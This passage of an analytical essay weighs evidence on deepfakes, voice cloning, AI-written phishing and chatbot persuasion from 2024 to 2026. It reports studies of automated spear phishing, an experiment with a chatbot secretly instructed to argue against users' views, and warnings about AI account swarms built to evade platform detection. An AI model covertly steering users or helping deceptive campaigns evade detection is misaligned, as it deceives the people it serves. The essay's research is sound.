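Caller ID, which displays a caller's number, was easy to fake because the network passed on whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. As internet telephony spread in the 2000s, scammers could cheaply make a call seem to come from a bank or a neighbor. Faked caller ID is a closer precedent for voice cloning than photo editing is, because both a false number and a cloned voice reach one person at a time, who must decide quickly.

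A US law signed in December 2010 banned faking caller numbers with intent to defraud. The practice continued, even though people knew about it. Ignoring calls from unknown callers protected people but also made it harder for doctors and schools to reach them.

Congress then addressed the phone network with a 2019 law that led the Federal Communications Commission to require large phone companies to authenticate calls on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature that records how sure it is that the caller is allowed to use the displayed number. The receiving company checks the signature and can label or block the call. Older parts of the network can't carry the signature, and a scammer who legitimately rents a number can still get a high-confidence signature.

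The problem persisted more than a decade after the first law. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) reported that state attorneys general had warned 37 phone providers over alleged breaches of the rules on automated calls. *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reported that complaints to the national Do Not Call Registry rose in fiscal 2025, although they cover unwanted calls of all kinds.

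A similar signature for voices would be much harder to build. A phone company knows which number it gave a customer, but it has no record of whose voice should be on the line. Calling back defeats both deceptions, because a scammer who displays a daughter's number does not receive the calls her mother makes to it. The exception is a "SIM swap", in which a criminal persuades the phone company to transfer the daughter's service to his own device. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million.

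## Have fake pictures and videos misled the public as feared?

A phone scammer has to fool one person for a few minutes. Anyone who wants to mislead a whole country needs a large audience, which is likely to include journalists, political opponents and the person in the picture, who can all check the fake. Newsrooms limited the harm from doctored photographs under similar conditions, so the Photoshop argument should be strong here. But photo editing mostly involved still pictures, and for most of the time since Photoshop appeared, hardly anyone could make a convincing fake video.

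### What fake video used to cost

Putting Tom Hanks into old footage of President Kennedy for *Forrest Gump* (1994) took effects specialists and a Hollywood budget. BuzzFeed made its 2018 fake of Barack Obama with widely available software, but it still needed a professional effects editor, about 56 hours of computer processing, and the comedian Jordan Peele to imitate the voice. In 2019 the journalist Timothy B. Lee spent two weeks and $552 replacing Mark Zuckerberg's face with a Star Trek android's in video of his testimony to Congress.

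In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which turned a typed request into an eight-second clip with matching speech and sound for a few dollars. OpenAI's Sora 2 followed in September. By autumn 2026, American political groups were using AI video in paid adverts. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a "hyper-real" advert in which a candidate for the US Senate laughs at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

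Cheap fakes never required any of this, so the marginal risk is whatever a generated video achieves beyond them.

### Was there ever a shortage of fakes?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) give the fullest argument against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argue that making fakes easier to produce won't mislead many more people, because people could already invent as much false material as they liked, and most of it went unnoticed. Attention is limited, so a new fake mostly competes with older ones. The average internet user sees very little false material, while a small group of very active users sees most of it. Those users tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they find false stories because they want them. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones.

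This argument fits partisan politics well, since people who are already sure that a candidate is a crook can find plenty to read that supports their view. It fits less well in the first hours of a war or a flood, when many people with no fixed view want to see what is happening and little genuine footage exists. It also depends on people mostly choosing what they see, but advertisers can pay to reach people who weren't looking for their adverts.

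Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better fakes will persuade more people. Photoshop already let fakers make a picture look real, and those who didn't bother may have had other aims, such as seeming homemade and authentic. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help reliable journalists. Because reliable material is so much more common, the three researchers say, AI would have to increase the appeal of false material 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable material for the technology to favor false material overall.

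That range comes from the following arithmetic. Suppose people see 99 reliable items for every false one. If reliable items become 1 percent more convincing, the total gain is 99 × 0.01, or about 1. The false item would have to become twice as convincing to match that gain. But this calculation treats all items as equally important. Ninety-nine accurate reports about football and the weather don't make up for a fake video that shows a candidate withdrawing two days before a vote.

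The claim that a false caption can mislead people as effectively as a perfect fake has better support. In May 2024 a video of Rachael Maskell, a British member of parliament, spread among right-wing users. In it she told a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. Verdict reports that the video was genuine but came from a refugee rally in 2015. Presenting it as recent was enough to mislead people, even though it looked like a deepfake because her lips seemed out of step with her words and the BBC logo seemed to move.

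In an experiment, the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and text were about as convincing. The videos predate today's generators, and because the researchers put them in front of people, the experiment can't show whether a deepfake would spread further than a false headline.

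Simon, Altay and Mercier give reasons to think the harm won't be catastrophic, but they don't conclude that society can leave the problem alone. They credit the rarity of false material in rich democracies to journalists and fact-checkers, who will need new rules and methods. They also warn that they have much less evidence from other countries.

### The 78 deepfakes of 2024

The 2024 elections were the first large test of these predictions because so many countries voted that year. In December 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, who also led the work on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide.

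Half of the cases (39) involved no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages, and told voters he was doing so. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. This half also included parodies and chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams using politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes.

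Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in every deceptive case, hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to get a similar result without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The most famous case was a robocall in January 2024 in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. But because it was a fixed recording, a human mimic could have made it almost as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the robocall $6 million, although a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

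These estimates show that someone could have made each fake without AI, but not that anyone would have. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that is a lot for someone who wants to amuse his friends. The estimates also cover only fakes made with the tools of 2024. Without AI, a realistic video of a particular candidate laughing at cards would require a very good lookalike or an effects team.

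A more common objection is that the database holds only known cases, so it leaves out the most successful deceptions, the fakes nobody exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, and point out that a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period has a similar number, 133. That is only partly reassuring, because the second list also includes only fakes that somebody noticed.

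Some kinds of fakes are easier to miss than others. If millions of people see a false video of a senator, she will probably hear about it and object. A fake photograph of ballots in a dumpster may go unchallenged because it doesn't show a particular person who could deny it. Fakes that circulate only in private groups are also easy to miss.

Fact-checkers in 2024 found far more cheap fakes than deepfakes: seven times as many in the American election, about ten times as many at one Indian organization, and over 20 times as many in Bangladesh. In one of the Indian examples, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech in which the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would not win. The true ratios may be lower, since a good deepfake is harder to recognize than a clumsy cut, but it would take a lot of undetected deepfakes to close the gap.

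The biggest falsehoods of the American campaign hardly needed pictures. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of false claims about immigrants eating pets or about hurricane relief.

### Wars and disasters since 2025

Breaking news has been a harder test for the argument about supply and demand. When Israel and Iran exchanged strikes in June 2025, AI-made videos of destroyed Israeli targets and Iranian missiles spread within days. The BBC's fact-checking unit, BBC Verify, found that the three most-watched fakes together had over 100 million views. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica that October, people shared AI clips of damage that never happened and of sharks in a hotel pool. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, AI pictures of his arrest circulated alongside old footage with false captions.

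A hundred million views doesn't mean that a hundred million people were deceived, because some viewers watched twice, some knew the clips were fake, and some probably didn't care. In earlier wars, people also reached large audiences by passing off video-game footage and film of older conflicts as current footage. So it isn't clear that AI has increased the number of people who hold false beliefs about wars.

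However, AI does weaken one of the old defences against fakes. When a fake is made from old footage, a fact-checker can expose it by finding the original. A video generated from scratch has no original, so journalists have to show that the event didn't happen, which is slow work in a war zone.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook in which the candidate Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw from the race. It was close to what people had long feared, a realistic and damaging fake released just before a vote. Connolly denounced it, and she won with 63 percent of the vote. She was easy to find and could say at once that she was still running, an advantage most victims of deepfakes don't have.

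The US midterms of November 2026 were a much larger test. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of adverts made or enhanced with AI.

| Count published | AI adverts found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |

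The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The third appears in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which puts the figure for the 2024 elections at $50,000. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a final total more than 3,000 times that of 2024. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 percent of the adverts.

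The project's researchers found the adverts through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, so they certainly missed some. Part of the increase during 2026 may come from them looking harder, and "enhanced with AI" covers more than deepfakes. But none of this could explain a rise from thousands of dollars to well over a hundred million.

The money was spent on showing the adverts to people. In October the average was about $620,000 per advert, so the few hundred dollars that AI might save on making a fake hardly matter. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's long-standing argument that the main expense is reaching an audience, which AI doesn't make cheaper. Lower production costs also can't explain the rise in spending, because campaigns could always afford a lookalike or an editor. More likely, AI video became good enough for television, or running a fake of an opponent became more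 acceptable.

The second explanation has some support. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes that cost, quality and distribution were what limited political deepfakes. It finds that influencers, consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because hidden attacks risked lawsuits and reputational damage. These risks resemble the professional penalties that kept news photographers honest, and such restraint can fade if a few campaigns abandon it without consequences.

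The midterms suggest that labelling of AI-made political adverts was fading in the United States. No federal law required a notice that AI was involved. By September, 69 percent of the AI-made adverts found by the Wesleyan Media Project, and 78 percent of the spending on them, carried none. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the share without a notice was above 70 percent in October.

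Some adverts are obviously fake even without a notice. Few people can have believed the one in which James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, threw a party where Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Other adverts mixed fakery with real material. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that a conservative nonprofit's adverts skewed the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. A viewer could know that the video was fake and still come away with a false idea of what Talarico believed.

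### Did the adverts change any votes?

Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026, and he won. Republicans, whose side ran most of the adverts, did badly in elections across the country. Republican strategists say campaigns are still learning how to use the technology, according to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

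Election results are weak evidence of how adverts affect voters, though. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and a party that expects to lose may run harsher adverts. In 2023, a campaign video by Ron DeSantis included fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. DeSantis later dropped out, but we can't infer from that whether the pictures reduced Trump's support.

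A small effect would be very hard to detect. Suppose a deepfake reaches a fifth of a state's 4 million voters and persuades 1 percent of those who see it to switch from one candidate to the other. Those 8,000 people would move the gap between the candidates by 16,000 votes, or 0.4 points. That would decide a close race, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not detect it, because the poll's margin of error is about 3 points either way.

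Even a well-run experiment would struggle. Suppose researchers randomly choose who sees the deepfake and then compare how the two groups vote. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 3.92 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference they hope to detect, in an evenly divided electorate and with the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect). For a difference of 1 percentage point, *d* is 0.01 and *n* is about 39,000. For 10 points it is about 400.

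The lack of a measured effect rules out only large effects. If deepfakes had swung elections by 10 points, somebody would have noticed by now, so the predictions of chaos should be judged wrong. Effects of a point or less could have happened several times without anyone knowing. Simon, Altay and Mercier expect any effect to be small because political adverts in general persuade few people. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on research on ordinary adverts, not on measurements of deepfakes.

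Researchers who met in Washington days before the midterms were similarly cautious. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that fundamental questions remain about how reliable and effective the technology is. Election officials worried that AI-generated content would undermine public trust in the voting process, a harm that would not show up in vote counts.

### Has the threat failed to materialize?

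Mike Masnick dismissed the fear of deepfakes in Techdirt in August 2026, but allowed that they could still become a problem. Warnings continued in October 2026, when The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* recalled that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and then warned about the midterms.

So far, the evidence on elections favors Masnick. There is no well-documented case of a deepfake deciding an election from 2024 to 2026, although the tools improved enormously and campaigns began spending substantial money on them. But he also writes that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem", which is hard to reconcile with the millions of sexualized pictures that Grok made in January or with the Arup theft.

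His claim that people have rightly called out most AI-altered content is also weaker than it sounds, because we can only count the fakes that somebody recognized. The war videos of 2025 count against it too, because fact-checkers exposed them only after tens of millions of views.

The most serious evidence against Masnick concerns fakes that influence people without fooling them. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes in 2024 seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus" and making misleading ideas about candidates stick. If so, exposing a fake undoes little of the damage, as with labels on retouched photos of models. However, Schiff's remark is an expert's impression, and political cartoons have done something similar for centuries. It shows that Masnick is measuring only one kind of harm, but it doesn't establish that the other kind is large.

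### The catch-22

In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Cavedon-Taylor (2025), a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, accepts that deepfakes have not disrupted elections as predicted, although they began hurting women almost immediately. A common explanation is that political fakes have to be believed and the technology isn't good enough yet. He rejects this because cloned voices already fool people who know the speaker, and because a crude fake can go viral when viewers glance at it on a phone. A disgusting fake may also damage a candidate whom nobody thinks guilty, by making voters associate the candidate with it.

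His own explanation is that politics is already so full of spin, broken promises and lies that voters are skeptical of everything. This skepticism protects them, and a deepfake adds so little to the existing deception that it is hardly worth making.

Suppose that reformers succeed in making politicians more honest. Voters would gradually become more trusting and easier to fool with deepfakes, so more people would make them. Deepfakes therefore give us a reason not to clean up politics. Cavedon-Taylor calls this a catch-22, because democracy suffers with or without the reforms. He offers the scenario only as a possibility, and he doesn't say that this reason against reform is decisive.

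Cavedon-Taylor answers the objection that a cleaner politics would include measures against deepfakes by arguing that these are separate problems. A politician owes voters honesty and can lose office for lying, while an anonymous faker in another country owes them nothing. He also doubts that detecting fakes would help much, since corrections spread less widely than the fakes and don't remove the unpleasant associations they create.

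The argument is weakest in moving from trust in politicians to trust in videos. People can come to trust a particular source without believing everything they see. When newspapers turned against faking around 1900, readers gained a reason to trust a photograph in a good newspaper, but not one from a stranger. A more honest senator would also be more believable when she called a video of herself fake. Cavedon-Taylor thinks that only an extraordinarily credible politician could persuade both supporters and opponents, and that sensible people would investigate anyway. But the senator doesn't need to persuade everyone at once if her denial makes enough people wait for the investigation.

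His explanation for why deepfakes didn't disrupt the elections is more persuasive than his worry about reform, and it changes what we can conclude from them. In Westling's account, people learned to judge pictures by their source, and publishers earned their trust. But if voters now dismiss deepfakes because they believe very little of what they see in politics, they will dismiss genuine evidence too. Either kind of adaptation can prevent disruption, so we can't tell from the election results which has taken place.

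## Does the comparison hold for text?

Anyone who can write has always been able to type a lie that looks just like a fact, so liars never needed a tool like Photoshop for text. A language model can't make the lie look any more genuine.

Swindling a stranger took a lot of work, though, because the swindler had to write fluently in her language, learn enough about her to be plausible, and keep answering when she replied. In phishing, a criminal poses as someone trustworthy, usually by email, to make the recipient click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. According to *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), mass phishing was easy but often clumsy before language models, while good spear phishing took time, research on the victim and a command of her native language.

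In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report spending about 23 minutes researching each target by hand and 10 minutes writing the message. Their software did both for about four cents per target. At $30 an hour, the manual work costs roughly $17, about 400 times as much.

Photo editing is a poor guide to what happens next, because most doctored pictures reached the public through editors who could reject them. Email spam is a better guide because, like AI-generated text, it is text that strangers can send directly to individuals at almost no cost, and people have had decades to learn how to contain it.

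### How spam became bearable

By 2003 about half of all email was spam, and early the next year Bill Gates predicted that the problem would be solved within two years. Spam still makes up nearly half of email, but most people see little of it. The problem has settled at a manageable level, mostly for reasons other than public awareness.

Spammers depend on volume because hardly anyone responds. In 2008, Californian researchers who had infiltrated a network of hijacked computers counted 28 attempted purchases from about 350 million adverts. Sending on that scale is hard to hide, and three defences take advantage of this:

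- Filters learn from mail that people have already marked as spam. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain word appears in 5 percent of spam but only 0.1 percent of honest mail. A message containing that word is spam with a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001), or 98 percent. Filters combine many such clues and also recognize links that recipients have reported.
- Blocklists record the servers and web addresses that spammers use, so that mail providers can refuse whatever comes from them.
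- Sender authentication lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish which servers may send its mail and sign each message digitally. The receiving provider can then reject forgeries.

Filters depend most on messages being alike. An invitation to a conference in the recipient's own field uses words that are just as common in honest mail, so the calculation above returns 50 percent, which doesn't help the filter classify the message. One person's complaint also protects the next person only if both get the same text or link. When Heiding and colleagues tried to reuse real spam in their experiment, many email programs blocked it, often because people had reported its text or links before. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which filters built on fixed signals such as keywords did much worse after a language model reworded the messages.

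Blocklists work even if every message is different, as long as the sender keeps using the same servers or addresses. Authentication doesn't depend on repetition, but it proves only that a message came from the domain it names. A criminal who buys a domain that resembles a university's can send messages from it that pass authentication.

### Two experiments on personalized phishing

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent each person one of four kinds of message. Of those who got ordinary spam, toned down until email programs accepted it, 12 percent clicked the link. The rate was 54 percent for an email written by human experts, 54 percent for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person could correct.

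With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35 to 73 percent. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, about research jobs, while the software wrote a different one for each person. The AI emails did about as well as this one well-aimed general email, so the experiment doesn't show that the personal details made them more effective.

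*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its regular security training. The researchers' software searched the web for each email address, found public information for about half of the staff, and wrote individual emails to most of those people. For comparison, a researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

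| Email | Sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by a researcher | 100 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who may use email differently from the rest. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information online, and about 6 percent of them clicked. Compared with that group, AI personalization multiplied the click rate by only about 1.7, and with so few clicks the true figure could be between about 1.2 and 2.5.

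More information didn't help the software either. Among the third of staff with the longest profiles, 6.3 percent clicked on a personalized email, barely more than clicked on a generic one. The researchers suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles until the specific details disappeared. Staff with long profiles may also have been more careful.

The human expert still did far better than the AI, but also cost far more. At $30 an hour, seven minutes of work costs $3.50, or about $14 per click. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. Criminals targeting one particular executive have little reason to replace a skilled writer, but those willing to target anyone can now personalize their emails cheaply.

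A real attack might get more clicks than the study did, because the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming and the software used small models that run on an ordinary research machine. The university also let the emails bypass its spam filter, which would tend to raise the click rate. But the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it, so the bypass mattered less than one would expect.

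A newer kind of filter may do better, because it considers what the sender wants the reader to do instead of whether the message resembles earlier spam. Heiding and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97 percent of them. It raised no false alarms, but they tested it on only 18 honest emails. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15 percent, which would make the filter useless to someone who gets a hundred honest emails a day.

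Other protections work after an employee clicks the link. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity besides the password and limiting what each employee's account can access. Like calling a relative back, these measures work however convincing the fake is.

The effect is harder to find outside experiments. Heiding and colleagues point out that phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. But complaints peaked at about 324,000 in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fell to about 193,000 in 2024. These counts exclude emails that nobody recognized as phishing, but they show no surge after ChatGPT's release.

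### Does it help to know the reader?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier argue against alarm. They accept that language models might tailor falsehoods to each reader, but doubt that this will persuade many more people, because generative AI doesn't improve the systems that deliver a message to a chosen person, and delivery is the expensive part. Studies of political adverts tailored to people's personalities had found small effects at best, and language models had no direct information about individual readers.

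The last point is less convincing now, because Czybik's software could find information about half of a university's staff using only an email address for each person. The point about small effects remains much more convincing.

One early experiment seemed to contradict it. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate online against either another person or the language model GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about them, such as their age and political affiliation. With that information, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would move toward its side by 81.7 percent compared with a human opponent. If a human had an even chance of winning someone over, GPT-4's chance would be about 64 percent. Without the information, it would be about 55 percent, and that difference from a human opponent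 could be random. Because each condition had only 150 debates, the 81.7 percent figure could be as low as 26 percent or as high as 161 percent.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the question in a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 British adults each chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale. They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

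| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.3 points |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |

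The researchers tried three methods of personalization, and none increased persuasion by more than one point. The number of checkable claims the model made mattered most. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion, but the more persuasive models were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of producing so many claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

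Smaller studies of personalization have found mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals that matched the reader raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, and appeals based on wrong information about the reader did worse than generic ones. Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes research in which customized messages did no better than a single basic argument.

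These results fit with the phishing experiments if personal details are better at getting attention than at changing minds. A phishing email has to stand out in a crowded inbox, but it only has to get the recipient to click. About 40 percent of the people who explained their reaction to Heiding's AI emails said the personal details made them trust the message. But participants in a persuasion experiment are paid to read what the model writes, so the text already has their attention.

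A later study by the same researchers also suggests that AI's advantage is that it saves labour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set language models against elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

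### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Nearly all of these studies ensure that a persuasive conversation takes place. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that people may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot unless they are paid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the chatbot has to wait for a chance to persuade.

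Researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

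The eight weeks of covert argument moved people by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. In an imaginary referendum, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert version by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the people with the biased version had seen any mention of it. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, but 40 percent still never saw a mention. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, their opinions shifted by only about 0.08 points, so passing remarks also seem to persuade much less than a direct argument.

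When a chatbot starts raising a subject more often, users may notice. They did in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. That supports Simon, Altay and Mercier on politics, although a shift of even half a point could matter if a company with hundreds of millions of users tried to sway them before a close election. The conclusion applies much less to fraud, because victims of romance scams have agreed to long, direct conversations, which are closer to the condition in which AI was most persuasive.

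### What scammers and propagandists have done with it

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Other personas, run partly by people and partly by software, then moved the men toward a "mentor" who pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. The scam is close to a possibility that Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside in 2023 as entirely speculative, that chatbots might form relationships with many people at once and then mislead them.

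OpenAI estimates that the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but most of its evidence comes from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not confirm their claims. Much of what they asked for was ordinary office work, such as help for Chinese-speaking supervisors communicating with Indonesian-speaking staff. In a second scam, fake lawyers offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud, and translation was the most common use of ChatGPT. This supports the idea that language models mainly save labour. However, OpenAI credits much of the dating scam's reach to paid adverts, which AI doesn't make cheaper.

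Propagandists have had less success. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were much more popular. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote an invented research institute on social media, where most of the posts got few views. For the institute's website, they relied on the much older method of copying. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 had been published elsewhere.

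A Chinese operation described in the February report still needed at least hundreds of staff to run thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows how that might change. It describes people who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several social networks.

These reports are the best public record of how people misuse ChatGPT, but they cover only users whom OpenAI noticed. The Chinese operation also used models on its own computers, where no outside company could monitor their use. OpenAI has a commercial interest in concluding that AI-written text was not decisive, although the uneven view counts support that conclusion.

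### Fake crowds

Propagandists who can make an opinion look popular don't have to win an argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of how AI could do this. A "swarm" here is a group of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can work across several social networks. Thousands of these accounts could join different communities and give each the impression that most people share an opinion.

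Social networks would face the same difficulty as email filters. Networks usually catch coordinated accounts because they behave too similarly to be independent, for example by posting the same text at the same time. Accounts that each have their own style and schedule could avoid detection. Schroeder and colleagues want networks to look continuously for subtler signs of coordination, but they expect attackers to adapt, and their goal is only to make attacks harder and more expensive.

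They present the harms as possibilities, not as things that have happened. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. It also distinguishes these swarms from groups of fake personas that people still direct, a description that better fits the operations OpenAI has exposed.

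Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, the closest precedent, relied on human staff. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues partly attribute this to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. Another explanation, based on Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument, is that the material mainly reached people who already wanted it. If so, a thousand more accounts would mostly reach the same people. An AI swarm that could infiltrate other communities would test this explanation.

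Swarms might also be used for harassment, where persuasion hardly matters. Schroeder and colleagues imagine thousands of AI personas sending tailored abuse to a journalist or politician and adjusting it to her replies. She may suspect most of the accounts are fake and still decide to leave public life, especially if she can't tell which threats come from a real person.

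## Can people and software still tell what is fake?

Editing a photograph by hand leaves traces, and analysts know where to look for them:

- Shadows cast by one light all lead back to it. An analyst can draw lines from the tips of the shadows through the objects that cast them, and see whether the lines meet at one point.
- The common JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each. A figure pasted in from another JPEG has gone through this twice, often with different settings or with its blocks out of line with the rest.
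- Filling a gap with a copied piece of wall or crowd leaves two nearly identical patches, which software can search for. The repeated civilians in Brian Walski's Basra picture were a mistake of this kind.
- Tiny irregularities in a camera's sensor leave a faint, fixed pattern across its pictures, and a pasted area lacks it.

Shrinking a picture or saving it again can destroy many of these traces, so the original is usually the best evidence. World Press Photo asks for camera files for this reason, and anyone can use an image search to look for earlier copies.

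A wholly generated picture has no original to find and no pasted area to spot. It may still contain impossible shadows, and generators leave their own statistical patterns, but those patterns differ between generators and change with each new version. This can make a fake easier to create than to expose, a gap called detection asymmetry.

### What people can see and hear

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.5 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They scored 62 percent for audio, 57 for video, 53 for images and 52 for text. All four estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with either guessing or modest skill. The true figure for video, for example, could be as high as 67 percent.

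Newer tests often report only how many fakes people spotted, which is easy to misread. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of people speaking to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers spotted 52.6 percent of the fakes, which the researchers call near chance, but mistook only 24 percent of the real clips for fakes. If they had seen no difference, they would have called both kinds fake equally often. Their average accuracy across real and fake clips was 64 percent, so the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result.

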